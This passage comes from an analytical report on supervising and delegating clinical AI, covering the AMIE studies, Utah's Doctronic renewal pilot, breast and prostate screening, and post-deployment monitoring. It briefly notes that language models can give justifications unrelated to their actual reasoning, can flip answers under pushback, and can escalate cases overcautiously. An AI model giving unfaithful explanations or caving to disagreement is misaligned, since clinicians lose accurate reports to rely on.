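To see why, suppose supervisors would stop a share *p* of all chats in the long run. The chance of seeing no stops in *n* independent chats is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

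*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were above 3%, the chance of seeing 100 chats without a stop would be less than 5%.

The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. If AMIE had talked with all those patients, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, supervisors would have to watch 3,000 chats without needing to stop any. At half an hour per chat, that would take 1,500 hours of physicians' time. Any hospital hoping to withdraw live supervision later should take this into account.

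Even the 3% figure is a little low, because it treats all 100 chats as tests of the same system. After 50 chats, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays. They expected only a minimal loss of performance and may well have been right. But each model was tested in only 50 chats, which gives a bound of 6%, and a hospital that ran AMIE on a newer model would have no chats from which to calculate a bound.

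The bound also applies only to patients like the ones in the study. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. No participant went on to emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises a patient who needs it. Patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

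Screening wasn't perfect either. Two more people had already started chatting with AMIE when one turned out to have a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern. Their appointment records gave other reasons for the visit. This would presumably happen regularly in ordinary use, so a role specification would need to name someone to notice it and take over the conversation.

### What the treating clinician received

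The supervisor and the clinician who later treated the patient were always different people. The treating clinician received an automatic summary and the transcript, which included the possible diagnoses. AMIE also produced a management plan, but the researchers kept it for their own evaluation and did not show it to patients or clinicians.

In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to review the material they received before the visit. This was partly because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email each transcript. In 75% of the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

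The supervising doctor's job ended with the call. The treating clinician took over up to five days later, sometimes without knowing what AMIE had told the patient. In the meantime, the patient had a list of possible diagnoses and no designated person to ask about it. TechTarget reports that one clinician thought a patient had become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility.

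AMIE's long lists of possible diagnoses probably make patients more likely to worry. The eventual diagnosis was among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, but was first in only 56%. A long list is useful to a doctor, but more worrying for a patient who doesn't know which diagnoses are unlikely. The four stop criteria might not catch this worry, because it may only start after the call. A better protocol would have the supervisor go through the list with the patient and name someone to contact before the appointment.

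Live supervision also takes more physician time than it saves, because somebody has to watch the whole chat and the patient still sees another clinician afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues call it resource-intensive but suggest it could serve as a gold standard for safety. That seems fair for an early trial, but a clinic short of doctors can't use it routinely.

The telehealth company Alan has tried a compromise with its chatbot, Mo. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation. The doctor no longer has to watch continuously, but still has to be available while the patient is chatting.

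### Delayed supervision

Vedadi and colleagues, who also work at Google, propose separating the conversation from the oversight. Their version, guardrailed AMIE, takes the patient's history but withholds individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a management recommendation tailored to the patient. An overseeing physician later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient.

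The process has four steps:

1. AMIE interviews the patient, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. A separate AI component checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary.
2. AMIE summarises the history for the patient to correct, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
3. The system writes a structured note with its findings, diagnoses and proposed plan, along with a draft message to the patient.
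4. The physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits either the note or the message, and then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This is sign-off, except that the physician approves a whole consultation she didn't attend. It also complicates urgent cases, because telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance arguably counts as individual advice. A hospital would therefore need an exception for emergencies and a way to reach a doctor immediately.

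The researchers tested the system in simulated text consultations. Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human control groups, one of 20 early-career physicians and the other of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, worked under the same restriction on advice as AMIE. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers without knowing who had conducted each consultation. Independent physicians then rated the results, and an AI rater scored whether the diagnosis was correct.

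| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

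AMIE did well, but these figures don't show that it is a better clinician than the people in the control groups. The physicians had to interview patients by text without mentioning a diagnosis, nearly the opposite of how they normally work. Medical schools often teach students to let a suspected diagnosis guide their questions, and the control groups had no special training in suppressing this habit. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow was designed around AI and that the comparison probably underestimates clinicians. Actors with prepared answers are also easier to interview than real patients, and a text chat leaves out the physical examination and what a doctor learns from a patient's voice or appearance.

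Overseers needed about 40% less time for each AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. At that rate, a doctor could oversee five cases in the time needed to conduct three. This saving is modest and comes from comparing two separate studies. It might be smaller compared with ordinary spoken appointments, since typing to patients is slow. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those of the human groups, probably because its notes were longer, and the overseers found the work demanding.

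### What the overseers missed

The overseers accepted AMIE's message to the patient in 56 of the 60 scenarios, but independent evaluators thought the overseer had made the right decision in only half of the 60. In 43.3%, the evaluators judged that the overseer hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7%, that there hadn't been enough information to send one.

The edits didn't reliably help either. They improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 scenarios and worsened them in 13, whereas they tended to improve the human groups' diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of this could be regression to the mean, because AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. But we would also expect this pattern if reviewers wrongly changed even a modest share of correct outputs.

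The overseers improved AMIE's follow-up recommendations but tended to make its choice of investigations worse. They also consistently corrected invented details, according to the researchers' qualitative review. In one case, AMIE omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen from its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. An overseer who read only the note would have found this reasoning sensible, and would have had to check the transcript to notice the omission.

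One possible lesson is to give overseers a narrower task. They could check the note's facts against the transcript, decide whether the patient needs more urgent care, arrange follow-up, and change the list of diagnoses only for a specific reason. They should also be able to contact the patient. The study gave them only two options, and in interviews several found this too restrictive and wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or speak to the patient directly. The researchers gave them no special training, so trained overseers might do better.

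### The nationwide trial

Neither study can show whether supervised AI improves care. The Lancet study had no comparison group, so it can't support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over the usual workflow, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. Google announced the Lancet publication in October 2026 in a post by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The post's title is a plausible reading of the interviews, in which clinicians described patients as better prepared.

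Google plans to address this through a randomised trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the trial in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. It would recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare the AI system with standard clinical practice in virtual care. The launch depended on approval from an ethics board, and no results seem to have been published so far.

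The announcement doesn't specify how physicians will supervise the system. The type of supervision could matter as much as the choice of model, because results from a trial in which a doctor watches every chat would be a poor guide to a service in which one doctor approves cases in batches at the end of the day.

### How far the trainee analogy goes

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare overseeing AMIE to overseeing clinicians in training, who talk with patients under close supervision. Clinicians in the Boston study also compared AMIE to a trainee, but they disagreed about the level. Those who treated the patients compared its transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, while the supervisors described AMIE as a resident-level tool. A resident has a medical degree and far more freedom to act than a student.

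The analogy between AI and trainees is appealing because supervision lets hospitals use trainees safely before they are fully competent. Whether supervision does the same for AI depends on why it works for trainees.

After a few months, a good supervisor knows a trainee's weak points, such as ordering too many scans or hesitating to ask for help, and checks the trainee's work accordingly. An AI's weak points are in one respect easier to find, because researchers can test it on thousands of cases. They have found that AMIE's management plans are less practical and less cost-effective than those of primary care clinicians. But this finding is in a research paper, and supervisors have to be told about it. The seven supervisors in Boston watched an average of about 14 chats each, and the underlying model changed halfway through. Residents don't change that abruptly, and what the supervisors had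 learned about the AI may no longer have applied.

AI systems can also make mistakes where a supervisor wouldn't think to check. For example, a system might take a careful history but describe a past operation as upcoming, which a medical student who had taken the same history would be unlikely to do. Supervisors tend to assume that someone who handles the hard parts of a case well has got the easy parts right. That assumption is usually correct for people but much less reliable for AI.

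Supervisors can also question a trainee. If a resident thinks that an inflamed gallbladder is unlikely, the attending can ask where the pain is, and may discover that the resident never pressed on the abdomen. In the guardrailed AMIE study, overseers had the transcript and a fixed note. A hospital could let overseers question the model, which would help them find out what the patient had or hadn't mentioned. It would be less useful for finding out why the model reached its conclusion, since a language model can produce a convincing justification that doesn't reflect how it got there. Language models also tend to change their answers when a user disagrees, so a different answer after "are you sure?" isn't strong evidence that the first was wrong. Trainees also defer to senior doctors, but they can go back and examine the patient.

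An AI system is least like a group of trainees in the variety of its errors, because it can make the same error with every patient. Suppose a clinic has 20 trainees who each see 50 patients a month. If one trainee habitually forgets to ask about blood thinners, 50 patients a month are affected. If an AI system with the same habit talks to all 1,000 patients, all of them are affected. The supervisors may not notice, because each sees only a fraction of the cases.

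Rare faults are even harder to spot. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 200 chats, and ten supervisors each review 100 chats and catch it whenever it occurs. About six of them would never see it. Most of the others would see it once, correct it and reasonably consider it a one-off. But across all 1,000 chats, the fault would appear about five times, which should be enough for somebody with access to all the corrections to spot a pattern.

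A supervisor's correction does not by itself change how an AI system behaves. A resident who hears on Monday that she should have asked about blood thinners will probably ask on Tuesday, but the AI system will repeat the omission until the developer changes it. This suggests a task that supervisors of trainees don't usually have. Every correction should go into a shared log with the software version, and somebody should read the log regularly. One advantage is that the developer can then fix a fault for every patient at once, whereas 20 trainees would each have to learn the lesson separately.

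Of the three features, questioning carries over in part. Knowledge of weak points carries over if the hospital collects it and the model stays the same, but varied errors largely don't. Delayed supervision still makes sense on these terms, but it looks less like a consultant supervising a trainee than a physician auditing a very large practice in which every clinician has the same habits.

### When a trainee's plan comes from an AI system

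A senior clinician may also be supervising an AI system without knowing it. In a hypothetical case, a resident sees a 67-year-old man who has been tired and short of breath for a month. She enters his symptoms into a chatbot, which suggests anaemia caused by slow bleeding in the bowel and proposes a sensible set of tests. She presents this to the attending as her own plan and doesn't mention the chatbot.

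The attending has worked with her for a year. He knows she orders too many tests, so he looks at those first and finds them reasonable. He also knows she examines patients thoroughly whenever she suspects heart failure. This time the chatbot had already given her an answer, so she didn't think about heart failure for herself and never checked the man's ankles for swelling. The attending takes her silence about the ankles to mean they were normal and approves the plan.

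His supervision failed even though he did roughly what a good supervisor does. He was watching for the resident's usual mistakes, but the mistakes in the plan came from the chatbot. If he had asked why she considered heart failure unlikely, she could have repeated the chatbot's reasons and sounded as if she had thought it through. He might even have checked the plan with the same chatbot and counted its agreement as another opinion, although the resident's opinion had also come from it.

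In the Boston study, an attending could approve a resident's plan without having seen the AI output that influenced it. The protocol sent AMIE's transcript to the resident but not to the attending, because a resident might discuss a case with any of several attendings. There is no suggestion that any resident hid the transcript.

Hospitals could use the role specification to require trainees to tell their supervisor if an AI system contributed to the diagnosis, the choice of drug or the dose, and to record which system it was. If the rule also covered every spelling correction, trainees would soon comply without thinking. The supervisor would then ask what the trainee observed before asking for reasons. "What did you find when you examined his legs?" is a better question than "Why isn't it heart failure?", because the chatbot can't supply the answer to the first. The rule will only work if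 trainees who admit to using AI don't get worse evaluations than those who keep quiet.

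## Outputs that take effect without individual review

A protocol can also let an AI output take effect before anyone has looked at it, or after fewer people have checked it. Delegation here means only that the protocol permits this, and whoever delegates a task to an AI system remains accountable for it.

Hospitals usually let outputs take effect without individual review to save staff time, but this can also be safer, because someone reviewing a very accurate system may introduce more errors than she corrects. However, the hospital first has to find out how accurate the system is, usually by having clinicians review its outputs.

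A delegation has five parts. Suppose a hospital lets its sepsis software order lactate tests by itself. The eligible cases might be adults in the emergency department with a risk score above 0.8. The exclusions remove some of those patients, such as those receiving end-of-life care. An escalation rule sends a case to a person when the software can't process it, for instance because vital signs are missing. The audit sample is the share of completed orders that somebody checks afterwards. The condition for withdrawing review states what evidence the hospital needs before it stops checking each order in advance.

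### Utah's prescription renewals

The best-documented attempt to write all this down is in Utah, where the company Doctronic began a pilot of AI prescription renewals in January 2026. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a particular product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the field must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

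The signed contract, which Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how the system renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the label against Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, and escalates the case to a physician if it finds a more recent dose or schedule. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

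Complex, contradictory or worrying cases go to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

Review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
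| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Some published accounts of these thresholds are wrong. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, but the agreement sets a single total of 250 patients across all drugs. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that physicians review a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every decision in that phase.

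The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase begins, so reaching 250 patients isn't supposed to be enough by itself. The agreement lists benchmarks for safety, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for meeting them. The AI office therefore largely decides when the condition for withdrawing review has been met.

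### The first phase had doctors in it

Many readers will have heard that Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions by itself. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in its headline that the state had let an AI renew them "without a doctor". Doctronic encouraged this impression by advertising, in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop".

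That describes the plan for later phases. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's page on the pilot. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in that phase after seven months. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, correctly described the first phase and added that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

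The state's page also records no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. This is reassuring about the AI and physicians together, but it can't show what would have happened without them. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, so the pilot apparently needed an extension to continue past October 2026.

### Which drugs the AI may renew

Excluding certain drugs is probably the pilot's strongest safeguard, because it works even when the AI misjudges a patient. The pilot covers about 190 common maintenance drugs. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

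The same memorandum shows that the last of those exclusions is hard to apply. The list still included flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone and the diuretic chlorthalidone. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticized the list, the office proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs. It also wanted the AI to ask about signs of bleeding before each blood thinner refill and escalate if the patient reported any. For chlorthalidone, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days. These rules are sensible, but it is odd that a list meant to exclude drugs requiring laboratory monitoring needs them.

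This matters because the office relied partly on the exclusions in deciding whether Doctronic should need access to each patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital stopped the drug last month. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask for a reason if they decline.

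The office gave three reasons for this: the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most, several established ways of renewing a prescription rely on similarly thin information, and the pilot should produce useful data. The office also thought that a strict requirement might shut out many of the people whom the pilot could help most, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. That concern is serious, but a patient without a regular doctor also has nobody else to notice that a drug no longer suits her, so an error by the AI could go uncorrected for longer.

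### The licensing board's objection

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every refill calls for clinical reassessment because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without reassessment, they said, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years.

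The state refused the next day. Officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

The office's memorandum, two weeks later, contains a better answer to the board, which had described how renewals ought to work rather than how they often do. The office noted that a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent results, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on the dispensing history. It admitted that it had little precise data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, and that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information that a text chat lacks.

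Still, physician review in phase one was a weak reason to dismiss the board's concern about an AI system authorising refills, because the agreement's later phases would allow that. The American College of Physicians (ACP) later made the objection more precise, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was clear, independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Relations have improved since then. Utah's AI office has set up a working group with the board, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, announces an independent evaluation and an advisory group that includes several clinicians. One of the advisers is Mark Sendak, who worked on Duke's Sepsis Watch.

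### The first five months

The most recent detailed results cover the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives these figures:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%.
- Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.
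- Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged 31% overcautious.

At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce roughly 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which a physician would question, and up to 87 unnecessary escalations. The office welcomed the overcaution in a new system, which seems right because an unsuitable renewal can injure a patient, while an unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time.

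Fierce Healthcare reports a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information, and must therefore have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of those cases.

The 97% is hard to interpret because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the AI's score but never lower it. The second physician might have disagreed with the AI on some of the 91% of cases where the first agreed. A fair test would also send the second physician a random sample of those cases, without revealing which ones the first had agreed with.

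The published data also come from Doctronic's own physicians and cover only a small sample. The state's page reports only anecdotal benefits, such as help in several languages and service at night, because the state scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians review all 250 patients in the first phase and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 3/250, or 1.2%. At 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. A clean first phase would therefore rule out a terrible system, but it couldn't distinguish an excellent one from one that harms 1 in every 200 patients.

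The bound gets worse on closer inspection. Once review stops, the dangerous errors are those among the renewals the AI approves, since escalated cases still go to a physician. If it approves 72% of requests, the first phase tests about 180 approvals. (The table uses the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for small samples.)

| Clean cases | Upper bound on serious errors |
|---|---|
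| 250 patients | 1.2% |
| 180 approved renewals among them | 1.7% |
| 20 patients taking one class of drug | 14% |
| 1,250 patients, after phase two | 0.24% |

The third row shows why it matters that the 250-patient threshold applies to the whole list rather than to each class. The list has about 190 drugs, so if each patient has a single renewal, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Common drugs will make up most of the sample, and the state could reach phase two with almost no evidence about the blood thinners. A separate threshold for each risk group would be slower but much more informative. For example, the state could require 250 reviewed patients on blood thinners before review stops for those drugs, regardless of the rest of the list.

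The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

The audit in phase three is even more limited. If there were 2,000 renewals a month and two contained a serious error, a 10% sample would include one of those errors about every five months, and a 5% sample about every ten. Such an audit can detect a common fault, but to find rare ones the state will depend on complaints, pharmacists and system-wide monitoring.

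### Agreement is not correctness

Even a high agreement rate in a large sample wouldn't show that the AI was right. Two invented situations, each with 100 recommended renewals, can both produce the 91% in Utah's data.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable renewals the AI recommends | 0 | 10 |
| Of these, physicians question | 0 | 6 |
| Suitable renewals that physicians question | 9 | 3 |
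| Agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Unsuitable renewals that go through | 0 | 4 |

The same agreement rate can occur when all of the AI's recommendations are suitable but physicians needlessly reject some, and when one recommendation in ten is unsuitable and four patients get a drug they shouldn't have.

Physicians who have seen a recommendation also tend to move towards it, as the dermatologists' questions in the CORA study showed. In Utah, the physicians also judged whether renewal was appropriate from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, or the patient misunderstood the question, the physician would have the same incomplete history and would probably reach the same conclusion, so their agreement would not be evidence that the renewal was appropriate.

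Doctronic also rates the risk of cases in which the AI and the physician disagreed, and the reported cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are useful, but they leave out cases in which the AI and the physician agreed and were both wrong.

In its slides, the state makes the stronger claim that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If the reviewers had worked independently, this would suggest that the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion. To test this properly, a physician could interview a random sample of patients and decide about each renewal before seeing the AI's answer. Someone would also have to find out what happened to the patients afterwards.

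### Accountability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, who studies health law at Stanford, objected in a JAMA Health Forum commentary, summarised by TechTarget, that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

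The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It is good that the office caught this, but it would have been better to do so before patients started using the service.

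Under the contract, the licensing division agreed not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI only as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. In phase three, most renewals could therefore carry the name of a physician who has never seen them. This protects the physician, but a pharmacist who reads the name may reasonably assume that the physician made a decision.

Mello's second concern already looks justified. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians thought overcautious. But physicians thought 31% of escalations overcautious and 69% justified, and a looser setting may approve some of the renewals that were rightly escalated. Any such change should restart the count of reviewed patients, at least for the kinds of case that the AI used to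 escalate. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs to the list later.

The state announced three more pilots in October 2026, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expansion. One pilot, from Nolla Health, lets an AI system write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels, which Doctronic's system is not allowed to do.

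Nolla's agreement has a much clearer condition for withdrawing review. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), reviewers must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who isn't eligible for the drug. The condition must also define agreement, because Doctronic would fail a 95% test if agreement were measured by the first physician's opinion but would pass using the 97% figure.

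The strictness of the hard-stop rule depends on how many patients who should trigger a hard stop turn up. Physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). If five of those patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%. Testing the system on 300 fictional patients with known hard stops would lower that bound to 1% if it caught them all, without putting anyone at risk, at least for the kinds of hard stop the testers included.

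HealthDay reports one clear improvement in independence, since a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

Utah's approach won't transfer everywhere. The state has waived only its own enforcement, so federal device law still applies, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. AB 1979 will probably rule out anything like phase three in California clinics from January 2027, because renewing a prescription is a licensed function.

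### One reader or two

Delegation in medical imaging has a longer history and, in breast screening, far better evidence. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could identify which mammograms need only one radiologist.

Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI group required about 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The false-positive rates were similar.

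Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, are a better test of screening than the number of cancers detected, because some detected cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues, in The Lancet (2026), reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do, but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval extends to an 18% increase.

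Utah lacks this kind of evidence. A tumour that appears a year after a clear mammogram counts against the system whether or not the radiologist agreed with the software that day. MASAI also delegated less than Utah plans to, because a radiologist still read every mammogram, so a hospital can't use the trial to justify leaving low-risk mammograms unread. The trial used one AI system in one Swedish region, which is another reason to be careful about applying its results elsewhere.

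### Scans that no radiologist reads

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed pathway for prostate MRI in which software sorts scans into three groups: those it confidently judges free of significant cancer, those it judges negative with less confidence, and those in which cancer is likely. The AI output would be the final diagnosis for the first group, and the other two would go to radiologists.

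Their paper is a legal analysis without performance data, though it cites a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage. If that means 125 of every 1,000 scans go unread, the hospital would be taking on a new risk, and whether the saved work justifies it depends on how many cancers are among those 125.

Cancers that the software misses would be hard to find, because nobody looks at the scans it clears and the error may not surface for years. A radiologist does see the scans it flags, and can correct the mistake if the man is healthy. The hospital would need to send radiologists a random sample of cleared scans, mixed in with the others so that they don't know which ones the software has cleared. It would also have to follow the cleared patients over time.

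European law doesn't settle who should do this, and Shojaei and colleagues find that guidance on human oversight remains limited. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a hospital to assign competent overseers, but a cleared scan has no reviewing clinician to assign. The natural reading is that the overseer would monitor the software's overall results and have authority to suspend it. A hospital should define this role in writing, because a radiologist "responsible for oversight" might otherwise seem answerable for scans she never saw.

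### Retinopathy screening and who pays for errors

Autonomous AI diagnosis has been legal in the United States since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and no physician has to interpret the images. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

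Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it in 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without. The researchers compared its output with the judgement of an independent reading centre that used more extensive imaging, so the result did not depend on agreement from a clinician who had already seen that output.

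The software misses about one case in eight. That can still be acceptable when the disease progresses slowly and patients are tested repeatedly, particularly for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination. The delegation is also limited to one disease in adults not previously diagnosed with it, and every positive result goes to a specialist.

The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's performance when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. This matches the division of labour, since a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't catch the software's mistakes. It also gives the company a financial reason to keep the range of eligible cases narrow. Doctronic, by contrast, took on the decision but disclaimed responsibility for its consequences in its original terms of service.

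### Tying authority to evidence

The American Medical Association's 2019 policy, *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care*, offers a general rule for such cases, which is to base oversight on the risk of harm and the benefit, taking account of the intended use, the evidence of safety and effectiveness, the level of automation and the conditions of deployment. Under the policy, developers of autonomous systems should also accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, said in November's HealthDay report that AI would have to meet the same very high standards as humans to practise alone, and that he doubted current systems could.

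Under this approach, a license would cover specific uses of an AI system rather than the system in general. LumineticsCore's would cover the patients and cameras for which its developer has evidence. Doctronic's might cover renewals of a blood pressure drug with a long safety record, while a physician still approved each renewal of apixaban. This seems much better than relying on a single count of patients, although the policy doesn't specify how much evidence each step requires.

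Physicians should go back to reviewing the affected cases in advance if the developer retrains the model, adds a class of drugs or discovers a missed hard stop, because the evidence no longer covers everything the system does. Utah can cancel its agreement with Doctronic at any time and can impose new safeguards, but the agreement has no automatic rule for moving from phase three back to phase one.

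## Monitoring the system after it goes live

Utah plans to replace physicians' approval of each Doctronic prescription renewal with review of a small monthly sample, so the state will need some other way to notice if the system gets worse. Hospitals that keep clinician review need system monitoring too, because a reviewer sees one patient at a time and may miss a decline that shows only across many. The EU AI Act requires hospitals to do some of this monitoring and the Joint Commission recommends it, but neither specifies how poor performance must get before someone switches the system off.

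### Faults that a single case can't show

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 30%, and she turns out not to have it. Her doctor has no reason to think the model was wrong, since most patients with a 30% risk don't have sepsis. But suppose the model gives the same score to 200 patients over a winter, and only 20 of them have sepsis when about 60 should. The model has overestimated the risk for this group threefold, yet none of the doctors who reviewed these patients saw an error.

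Monitoring may also be the first serious test of whether a system helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some studies, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change the overall finding.

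### What to measure

A hospital can track six things, but the people who hold the data often can't fix the problems it reveals. The table shows a typical arrangement for a sepsis model that a hospital buys from a developer.

| What to track | Who holds the data | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Laboratory and IT staff | IT staff can repair a data feed; the developer can adapt the model |
| Accuracy | The hospital has the diagnoses; the developer may have the scores | The developer can retrain the model; the hospital can restrict its use |
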